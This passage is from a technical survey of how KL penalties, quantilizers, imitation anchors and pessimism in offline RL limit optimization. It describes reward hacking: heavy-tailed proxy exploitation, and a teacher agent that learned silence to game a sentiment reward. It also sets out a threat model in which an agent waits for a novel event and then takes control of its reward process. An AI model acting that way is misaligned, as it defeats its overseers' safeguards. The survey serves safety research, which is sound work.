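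An exact calculation is possible for a single event. Suppose the event has probability p under the reference. The cheapest way to raise it to a is to multiply the probabilities of all the responses that lead to the event by one factor, and those of all the others by another. The cost in nats is

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)].

Setting this equal to the KL limit gives the highest probability the event can reach:

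| Probability under the reference | KL limit of 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

For very small p, the highest probability that an event with reference probability p can reach is roughly the KL limit divided by ln(1/p). Because the logarithm grows slowly, an event that is a thousand times rarer under the reference policy can still reach more than half as high a probability. By comparison, with C = 10, a one-in-a-million event could reach at most one in 100,000.

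With a KL limit of 1 nat, a policy could propose a cure in almost a tenth of its responses even if the trusted policy proposes it only once in a million, but an equally rare disaster could become just as common. Tightening the limit to 0.1 nats lowers both maximum rates to 1.2%. These rates assume that the penalty uses the trusted policy itself. Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to a learned imitation of a person doesn't ensure staying close to that person.

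If the reference policy picks an option rarely enough, even a loose KL limit prevents the new policy from picking it often. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three options and a limit of ln 2 nats. The reference picks a and b about equally often and almost never picks c. The limit lets the new policy pick a or b nearly every time, but it can't pick c often enough to meaningfully affect people's welfare. Most of the comparisons used to fit the reward are against c, and they lead to a higher fitted reward for b than for a, although a is better for people. RLHF then picks b nearly every time. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference, but it doesn't correct a wrong ranking within that limit.

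### Heavy-tailed rewards

The square-root cap depends on extreme rewards being very rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high mean reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

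The construction picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of responses with reward above t to c/t. These responses alone then contribute at least c to the mean reward. As t grows, the policy produces them less often, and its KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero.

Suppose the probability of a reward above t is e^(−√t) under the reference policy, and we want a new policy whose mean reward is higher by 10. If t is one million, the new policy has to produce such a reward only once in 100,000 responses. Its KL divergence from the reference is then about 0.00001 × ln(0.00001/e^(−1,000)), or 0.01 nats. If t is 100 million, the same gain requires about 0.001 nats. If the tail were light, with probability e^(−t) instead, the gain would require about 10 nats however high the threshold.

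The true reward hardly changes, because the new policy behaves like the reference in all but one of every 100,000 responses. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has a light tail, its mean approaches a value no higher than the reference's as the KL approaches zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

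Such a policy is useless but not necessarily dangerous. But if a harm has a heavy tail under the reference, the same construction lets the expected harm grow without limit at almost no KL, so a KL limit doesn't bound it. A limit on C still keeps the expected harm within C times its value under the reference. A KL limit also doesn't cap heavy-tailed benefits, provided that the proxy can identify them.

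Training may not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow under an ordinary penalty, which could allow true improvement. They worry more about a fixed limit on KL, because a policy that has learned to exploit the proxy in a few responses can raise its score by making those exploits more extreme, whereas improving all its other responses would use up some of the allowed KL.

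The same work also has a more favourable result. If the proxy's error has a light tail and is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. But in real reward models, the error probably depends on the quality of the response.

The researchers tested two open reward models to find out which case applies, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

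Random samples rarely include the most extreme rewards, so the team also searched directly for text that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the mean reward by only about 0.02. These results suggest that the two reward models had light tails, but they don't rule out heavier tails in other reward models or under stronger attacks.

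### Rényi penalties

One remedy is to penalize large ratios more heavily than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

Dα = [1/(α − 1)] × ln Σ π(y) [π(y)/π0(y)]^(α−1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and ln C as α grows without limit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting this divergence restores a cap on the proxy reward.

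In the example with a threshold of one million, the KL is only 0.01, but the divergence of order 2 is about 977 nats. With a threshold of 100 million, the divergence of order 2 is nearly 10,000 nats. It therefore grows, instead of shrinking, as the policy targets more extreme rewards.

The best policy also has a different form. Unless the limit is loose enough for the policy to give only top-scoring responses, it multiplies the reference probability of each response with reward above a threshold s by a factor proportional to (R(y) − s)^(1/(α−1)), and gives all other responses zero probability. At α = 2, the factor rises linearly with reward above the threshold, as it does under the chi-squared penalties used in offline reinforcement learning. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and the factor becomes the same for all responses above the threshold, so the policy approaches a quantilizer.

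The theorem covers tails that fall at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. The cap grows with the divergence raised to the power 1/θ. For the tail in the example, θ is 1/2, so the cap grows with the square of the divergence. The cap is loose for small changes, since it stays above zero even when the two policies are identical. The theorem also doesn't cover power-law tails, which fall more slowly. A related theorem limits best-of-N's gain to about (ln N)^(1/θ), so best-of-N avoids the worst of the problem without any penalty.

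The extra protection has a price, because limiting large ratios also limits rare benefits. For an event with a probability of one in a million under the reference, the highest possible probabilities are:

| Quantity limited | Limit of 1 nat | Limit of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 9.5% | 76% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.13% | 15% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio, ln C | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

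Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on a small proxy reward model and judged the results with a stronger reward model, which stood in for the true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but exaggerates the extremes. Under the KL penalty, the stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger reward model's scores typically rose and then levelled off.

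In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from an attack on the reward model. The researchers trained a policy to produce token sequences that the reward model would score highly, even if they made no sense as text. A separate reward model then scored the decoded text. This second score again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

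Both experiments used the same penalty weight for every order. Since the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, the same weight gives a stronger penalty at higher orders. Some of the added stability may therefore come from the stronger penalty rather than the different treatment of extremes. Comparing the Rényi penalties with a range of stronger KL penalties would help separate the two effects.

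### Where the true reward peaks

A proxy can also stop being useful well before the policy reaches any cap on the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* with a synthetic test that later work has often copied. They replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxies on its judgments, then optimized GPT-3-based policies against these proxies.

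The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. With d = √KL, the researchers fitted these curves:

best-of-N: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. The team chose the curve's form using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and that form then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

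Choosing responses with higher proxy scores would keep raising the gold reward if that reward were normally distributed and the proxy's errors were independent of it and either normally distributed or bounded. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

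"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward available at a given KL. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller KL, as stopping early would have done, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar improvement. A policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting reward, so a large KL doesn't prove that a policy has been heavily optimized.

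The pattern also appears in direct alignment methods, which train a policy on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured the trained policies' win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data are stronger evidence for a peak than for either formula.

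Overoptimization is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues that found four possible patterns as selection becomes stronger: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a rise. A proxy that overstates every reward by the same amount is inaccurate, but it ranks responses correctly, so more selection does no harm. Softer selection can also help when the proxy is poor. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that sampling from the N draws, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be chosen, reduced overoptimization compared with always taking the top one.

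Aouad and colleagues ask how large a KL limit the training data can justify. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and the training data consist of M comparisons between pairs of responses. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the others. If every response were relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons would cap the gain at about 3.8σ, and 300,000 would raise the cap only to about 5.2σ. Raising the KL limit much beyond ln(pM) adds no guaranteed gain, and in practice the policy may exploit the proxy's errors.

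They then repeated the synthetic test with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used best-of-N with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, curves based on √(ln M) and ln M explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in peak gold reward, a difference too small to favor either. For the two larger proxies, trained on comparisons without added noise, the √(ln M) curve fitted significantly better.

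The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, but real reward models generalize to new responses. A proxy that generalizes well could therefore support a larger KL limit than the formula suggests.

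## Agents anchored to imitations of people

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit how far an agent departs from its reference policy. But when the trusted policy is a person's behavior, nobody can write down the probability of each action. Designers therefore train a model to predict the person's actions and use the model as the reference. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can stay close to such a model and still behave nothing like the person.

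### Close to the model but far from the person

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose a person never takes an action, but a model trained on the person's behaviour gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence of the person from the model is only 0.01 nats. If a new policy takes the action 10% of the time, its divergence from the model is 0.144 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite because the person never takes the action.

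Better prediction doesn't solve the problem. Predictive models learn by minimizing the first of these three figures, the divergence of the person from the model. That figure is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the person does, but it hardly rises if the model gives a small probability to something the person never does. A good predictor therefore gives a little probability to anything that can't be excluded.

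This matters most in new situations. A Bayesian imitator considers many hypotheses about how the person chooses actions. It averages their predictions, weighting each hypothesis by how plausible it was at the start and how well it has predicted the person since. Hypotheses that agree about everything the person has done so far can disagree about what the person would do in unfamiliar circumstances. The imitator has no evidence to choose between them, so it gives some probability to each.

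An imitator that only acts on its predictions will rarely do anything strange, because it gives strange actions low probabilities. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and they reply to six arguments that they would. The risk arises when designers add an optimizer, which looks for whichever of these unlikely actions has the highest reward.

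### Waiting for something new

Cohen and colleagues prove their main theorem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are all computer programs. A program's initial weight halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations start with more weight. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, but it is a standard model of careful, open-minded prediction.

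The theorem concerns the moment when an event happens for the first time. From then on, some policy gets as close as we like to the maximum expected reward, while its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life is at most

Δ × ln 2 nats.

Here Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and a target level of reward, plus a constant for some fixed pieces of code. The proof shows that the imitator already gives some weight to this policy:

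1. Write a program that searches through possible policies until it finds one whose expected reward is above the target.
2. Take any program that predicts the person, and add an exception to it. The new program makes the same predictions as the old one until the event happens. After that, it predicts that the person will follow the high-reward policy.
3. The exception takes Δ bits, so the new program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the old one.
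4. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of data about the person can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
5. This is true of every program in the mixture. When the event happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that expect the person to start maximizing reward.
6. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it. The probability ratio is at most 2^Δ, and the KL divergence is at most Δ × ln 2 nats.

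Suppose Δ is 20 bits, which is much shorter than a real description would be. An agent with a budget of 14 nats can then switch completely to the high-reward policy and follow it for the rest of its life. With a budget of 1 nat, it can still switch about 9.5% of the time, because the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a million. A limit on C would keep the switch much rarer if the imitator gives it only this minimum probability. Neither limit guarantees anything relative to the person, who would never switch.

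The agent can also wait before deviating from the imitator. KL divergence accumulates over time, and copying the imitator adds nothing to it. An agent can therefore behave just as the imitator predicts for years, then use its whole KL budget when something unprecedented happens.

More training data helps little, because it affects the bound only by using up simple events. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to a person last month with the simplest new thing in that person's second month of life. The recent event was probably more complicated, but simple events never run out. Reaching the trillionth time step, for example, is far away but easy to describe. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They also note that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented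 road conditions despite enormous datasets.

By the theorem, the agent can get nearly the maximum reward, which is bad only if the reward is wrong. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could secure the maximum permanently by taking control of the process that sets its reward. If the reward were exactly what people want, the same loophole would let the agent carry out a cure that no person would have thought of. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a policy.

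Measuring distance by total variation, which adds up differences in probability, would make the problem worse. A limit on total variation lets the agent move a fixed amount of probability to the actions with the best expected proxy reward, however rarely the reference takes them. Cohen and colleagues prove that only these actions become more likely, even when the reference is the trusted person rather than a model.

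### A teacher that stops talking

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy for the teacher's. A small sentiment model scored each of the student's replies from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are words or word fragments.

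The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty on KL at every token, but couldn't find a setting that worked. A small penalty no longer mattered once the agent discovered a rewarding enough strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent that stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

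The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher's message was empty, the student's reply was usually empty too, and the sentiment model scored an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so an agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. The 10-nat limit was too tight for agents to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but they used nearly all of it to move toward this behavior, with moderate success.

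GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first policy named.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against the reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The agents used most of their KL on the first few empty messages. After several silent exchanges, Mixtral itself predicts more silence, so staying silent adds almost no KL. Because the agent doesn't spread its KL evenly, a budget of 20 nats can allow a bigger change than the average of about 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens suggests.

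The researchers confirmed this by training the agents further on 512-token conversations with the same total KL budgets. This halved the average KL per token, which should have made the agents behave more like the reference if that average were what mattered. Instead, the 10-nat agents left about the same fraction of messages empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger fraction empty. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total KL of a whole interaction. A per-token limit that seems strict can allow a complete change of behaviour if the interaction is long enough.

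The drop in quality could have occurred without any errors in imitation. Proxy rewards often mislead an optimizer even when the reference is exact, and a budget of 20 nats would let an agent always do something that the reference does in one conversation in 485 million. The evidence about imitation comes from the 10-nat agents. A budget of 10 nats would let an agent always do something that the reference does in about one conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, which is plausible, although nobody counted such conversations. If the researchers are right, Mixtral makes this behaviour more likely than real people do, and the agents exploited the difference.

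The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. The agents used silence, a simple behaviour, as the theory predicts. But the theorem also relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can search for them, and the researchers say their results don't verify this step.

### Asking for help when plausible models disagree

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It considers only the hypotheses about the person that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

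Suppose three models of a doctor are still plausible, and they make these predictions about the doctor's next prescription:

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Ask the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model 2 | 60% | 35% | 5% | |
| Model 3 | 65% | 35% | 0% | |
| Equal average | 65% | 33.3% | 1.7% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weights the three models equally gives drug C a probability of 1.7%, which an optimizer could raise. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero probability, and any policy with a finite KL divergence from this imitator must also give it zero probability.

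If the true description of the person is among the plausible models, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Dividing a policy's action probabilities by the imitator's therefore gives ratios at least as large as dividing them by the person's, so the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. Any policy that stays within a KL limit relative to the imitator also stays within that limit relative to the person. The same argument works for a limit on C, so it would also apply to a quantilizer.

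To decide which models count as plausible, the designers rank them by current weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. If the true model started with weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that probability is at least 99%. But the designers don't know which model is true, so they have to guess w. The guarantee also fails if none of the models describes the person exactly, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say that in many settings none will.

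A smaller α is safer but keeps more models in play, which means more disagreement and more questions. The three researchers prove that the imitator asks less and less often over time. More exactly, if we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results forever, the expected total is finite. For a choice between k actions, it is at most

k × (24/w + 12)/α³.

With two actions and the values of w and α above, this limit would allow the imitator to ask at each of the first 10³¹ steps. The researchers call the dependence on α and w a weakness and suggest that a long initial period of demonstrations would often reduce it.

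Their own small simulation had far better results than the formula implied. An imitator learned to describe suitable restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if its choices stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, most of which needed no recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The true model was always among the candidates, so the simulation didn't test what happens when every model is wrong.

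The pessimistic imitator is a stricter reference for the optimizer. There may be no policy within the KL budget, so the optimizer must be able to decline to act, ideally by asking a person instead. In the example, the optimizer can never prescribe drug C on its own while two plausible models assign zero probability to the doctor prescribing it, even if C is the best treatment. It has to ask the doctor, and the patient then gets C only if the doctor thinks of it.

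Cohen and colleagues have no experiments with such an optimizer, because nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator, even approximately, for a large model. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. They also accept that any KL limit strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could restrict superhuman intelligence. They hope for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

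### Stronger play from small changes

Games help show how much an agent can gain while staying near human behaviour, because winning is easy to measure. Imitation alone tends to produce players weaker than the people they imitate. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites Maia, a family of neural networks that predict human chess moves. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. In Go, imitators of top experts have not exceeded the middle expert level on online servers.

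Jacob and colleagues combined these imitators with a search program that looks several moves ahead. The program explores moves that the imitator predicts a person might play and chooses among them by their estimated chance of winning. In effect, it maximizes expected reward with a penalty for moving away from the imitator. The penalty is the reversed form of KL, which doesn't forbid actions the reference never takes.

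With the right penalty, the search won more than 85% of its games against the imitator playing without search. It also raised the accuracy of predicting people's moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for the strongest Maia model and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go games. Strong players plan ahead, so a model that plans can resemble them more closely than one that only copies their moves. Much of the gain in playing strength may therefore have come from catching up with the skill of the people in the data. The researchers did not test the chess and Go programs against human opponents.

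A policy can play much better than an imitator while staying close to it, because the imitator already plays good moves most of the time. If the imitator makes a losing mistake on 5% of its moves, it gets through only about 13% of 40-move games without one. The same policy with the mistakes removed has a KL divergence from the imitator of about 0.05 nats per move, or 2 nats per game, and makes no sequence of moves more than about eight times as likely. A policy that reliably plays a brilliant plan the imitator would play once in a million games is much further from the imitator.

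Diplomacy is a harder test, because players need one another's help. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and move at the same time. In the version without messages, they can cooperate only by guessing one another's intentions. Jacob and colleagues added an ordinary KL penalty to a search for strong moves and varied the penalty's weight, λ. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted people's moves about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against copies of the imitator.

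An anchored agent with a weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, got the best results in a mixed pool of eight agents. It averaged 32.9% of the score, compared with 31.3% for a similar search without the penalty and 7.9% for the imitator alone. An equal share would be 14.3%. Most of the gain over imitation therefore came from the search. The penalty didn't reduce the score and may have raised it slightly.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added training by self-play and entered the resulting Diplodocus agents in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one AI player and six humans, who didn't know which player was the AI. Among participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. The person in second place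 averaged 25%. Each agent's average had a standard error of 4 points, so the researchers don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

DORA, an agent that had learned only by playing against itself, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. It had earlier reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game, where it didn't need anyone's cooperation. In the seven-player game, a player who uses a move to request support gets it only if the others recognize the request, so knowing how people play is part of playing well. Human data therefore increased the achievable score here, although a reference policy usually limits it.

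Diplodocus is weaker evidence about what an agent can achieve under a strict limit. It assumed that the other players stayed fairly close to human behaviour, but apart from the first turn it chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. With a penalty this weak, the exponential reweighting multiplies a move's odds over an alternative by about 22,000 if the move adds 0.1 percentage points to the expected score. At λ = 0.1, the same advantage raises the odds by 1%. Winning was also the true goal in these games, so they didn't test whether an anchor protects against a faulty proxy reward.

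### Imitators that beat every player they learned from

An imitator can sometimes outperform its demonstrators without any reward. This is surprising because imitation learning generally aims only to match an expert, as the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on records of online chess games, using only games between players below a certain rating. The models saw the moves and results as text, but not the rules or the board.

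The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely move almost every time. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass those players at any temperature.

The researchers prove that an exact imitator can't earn a higher expected reward than the best player in their setting, where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. The imitator plays the average of all the players' policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs.

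Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote. Suppose each player finds the right move 60% of the time, and their mistakes are scattered over many other moves. An exact imitator is right 60% of the time, while one that always plays the most common move is right every time. If the players tended to make the same mistake, the vote would repeat it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that stronger players' moves were less varied, which leaves fewer scattered mistakes to remove, and they think this is why the third model didn't improve.

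Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to about 40%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The researchers stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

Playing this consistently can take a model a long way from its reference. In the example of the 60% players, always choosing the most common move adds 0.51 nats of KL divergence each time, or about 20 nats over 40 moves, which is the whole KL limit of the teacher that stopped talking. The game-playing policy reaches that total through a long series of moves that any of the players might have made, while the teaching policy reaches it through a sudden change to something a real teacher would hardly ever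 do. A total KL limit strict enough to prevent the teacher's sudden change would also rule out the consistent play.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two further ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated experts' statements about fictional people and places. They first reproduced the majority-vote result. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature.

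In the second kind of case, experts share misconceptions, so a vote among them fails, but each writes mainly about what they know. The model then learns most about each subject from the people who understand it, so even exact imitation can outperform every individual expert.

The third kind requires combining knowledge. One expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's official language, but neither can name the official language of the person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can learn to combine the two facts if it is biased toward simple solutions, because a general rule for combining facts is simpler than a separate answer to every question.

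This third route can take an imitator furthest beyond its sources, but it depends on the model's predictions about questions that none of its sources could answer. A preference for simple explanations helps the model here, but the same preference makes Solomonoff induction give weight to a sudden switch to maximizing reward. A pessimistic imitator would be more cautious and ask for help if its plausible models disagreed, but no single expert would know the answer.

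## Offline reinforcement learning and the limits of the data

An imitator learns only what people did. If the records also show how each action turned out, a learner can identify which actions worked and do better than the people who took them. Offline reinforcement learning does this with a fixed dataset, and its reference is the policy that produced the data. It suits settings where trial and error is dangerous or slow. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) give medical records and recordings of human driving as examples of such data.

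### Why rarely tried actions look good

Suppose a clinic has given its usual treatment to 999 patients and a rare treatment to one. The true average benefit is 1 for the usual treatment and 0 for the rare one, and individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. A simple learner picks the treatment with the higher recorded average. The usual treatment's recorded average will be very close to 1, but the single patient on the rare treatment has a 16% chance of a result above 1, which would lead the learner to give everyone a treatment with no average benefit.

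More data on the usual treatment wouldn't help. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that with these averages the learner's expected loss is at least 0.075, however many times the better action appears in the data.

Jin and colleagues call this problem spurious correlation. Each recorded average is equally likely to be too high or too low, but the learner looks for the highest one, which often belongs to the luckiest action. Luck matters most for actions with few records. If a clinic tried 100 worthless treatments once each, the best-looking one would show a recorded benefit of about 2.5 on average.

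Actions with no records can look even better, because a neural network gives them values too and no record exists to correct a value that is too high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a learner that always takes the maximum may then choose such an action. In tasks with many steps, the learner values each state (the situation at a given step) by the best action that seems available there, so one overestimate can spread backward and make every state that leads to it look attractive.

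### Pessimism step by step

The standard remedy is pessimism, which has three steps:

1. Estimate the value of each action from the records.
2. Subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which is larger for actions with fewer records.
3. Choose the action with the highest remaining value.

Chen and colleagues use a penalty of √(2 ln(4k/δ)/n), where k is the number of actions, n is the number of records for the action in question, and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. With two treatments and δ = 5%, an unlucky case looks like this:

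| Treatment | Records | True average | Recorded average | Penalty | Remaining value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 999 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Rare | 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 3.19 | −1.69 |

The rare treatment now wins only if its one patient has a result above about 4.1, which happens roughly twice in 100,000 cases.

For tasks with many steps, Jin and colleagues work backward from the last step. For each state and action, they estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, then subtract the penalty. Each state takes the value of its best action. Penalties therefore carry back to earlier steps, so a path that looks promising gets a lower estimated value from the start if it passes through states that the data cover poorly.

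Learners that can collect new data usually add a bonus for uncertainty, which leads them to try unfamiliar actions and find out how good they are. An offline learner can't try them, so it uses the same uncertainty estimates to rule those actions out, as *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

### What the data allow

With high probability, every action's true value differs from its recorded average by at most its penalty. Let b be the penalty for the best action. When the bound holds, the best action's true value is at most 2b above its remaining value, which is its recorded average minus b. The action that the learner chooses has at least as high a remaining value, and its true value is no lower than its own remaining value. The chosen action is therefore at most 2b worse than the best one.

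Only the best action's penalty appears in this result, so it doesn't matter how few records the bad actions have. Jin and colleagues extend the result to many steps, where the learner's shortfall is at most twice the total penalty the best policy would incur along its own path.

The size of the penalty depends on coverage. Let C be the largest probability ratio between the best policy and the reference, so that C = 100 if the best action makes up 1% of the data. With N records in total, Chen and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most

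4√(C × ln(4k/δ)/N).

With two actions, 10,000 records and δ = 5%, the learner comes within 0.13 of the best action if that action makes up half of the data. If the action makes up 1% of the data, the bound is 0.90, and the clinic would need 500,000 records to lower the bound to 0.13.

In tasks with many steps, the ratio compares how often each policy reaches a state and takes a given action there. The number of records needed for a shortfall of at most ε is then roughly

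S × C/((1 − γ)³ε²),

where S is the number of states and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. This can be far fewer records than an accurate model of the whole task would require, because the learner only has to know enough about the best policy's path.

No method can reliably do as well with far fewer records. Chen and colleagues construct a family of tasks that differ only in which of two actions is slightly better in each state. If the number of records is well below what the formula gives, any learner has at least a one-in-four chance of falling short by more than ε on some task in the family.

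The reference policy's own score doesn't appear in any of these bounds. A clinic that chose among 100 treatments at random would have poor results, but with enough patients its records would let a learner find the best treatment and use it every time. A quantilizer with a limit of 10 and the same clinic as its reference could use that treatment on at most one patient in ten. Records from excellent doctors who used only two good treatments would give a learner no way to improve on the better of the two.

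An offline learner can move this far from the reference because the records show how well each treatment works, but they include only what the clinic measured. If the best treatment has a side effect that the reward leaves out, a learner that always uses this treatment makes the side effect up to 100 times as common. Jin and colleagues do not limit how much the learned policy can differ from the one that produced the data, so their guarantee covers only the recorded reward.

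No guarantee of this kind can extend to actions outside the data without further assumptions. If a treatment has never appeared in the records, they would be the same whether it cured everyone or killed everyone. A learner that uses the treatment risks killing everyone, while a pessimistic learner avoids it and may miss the cure. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value is high.

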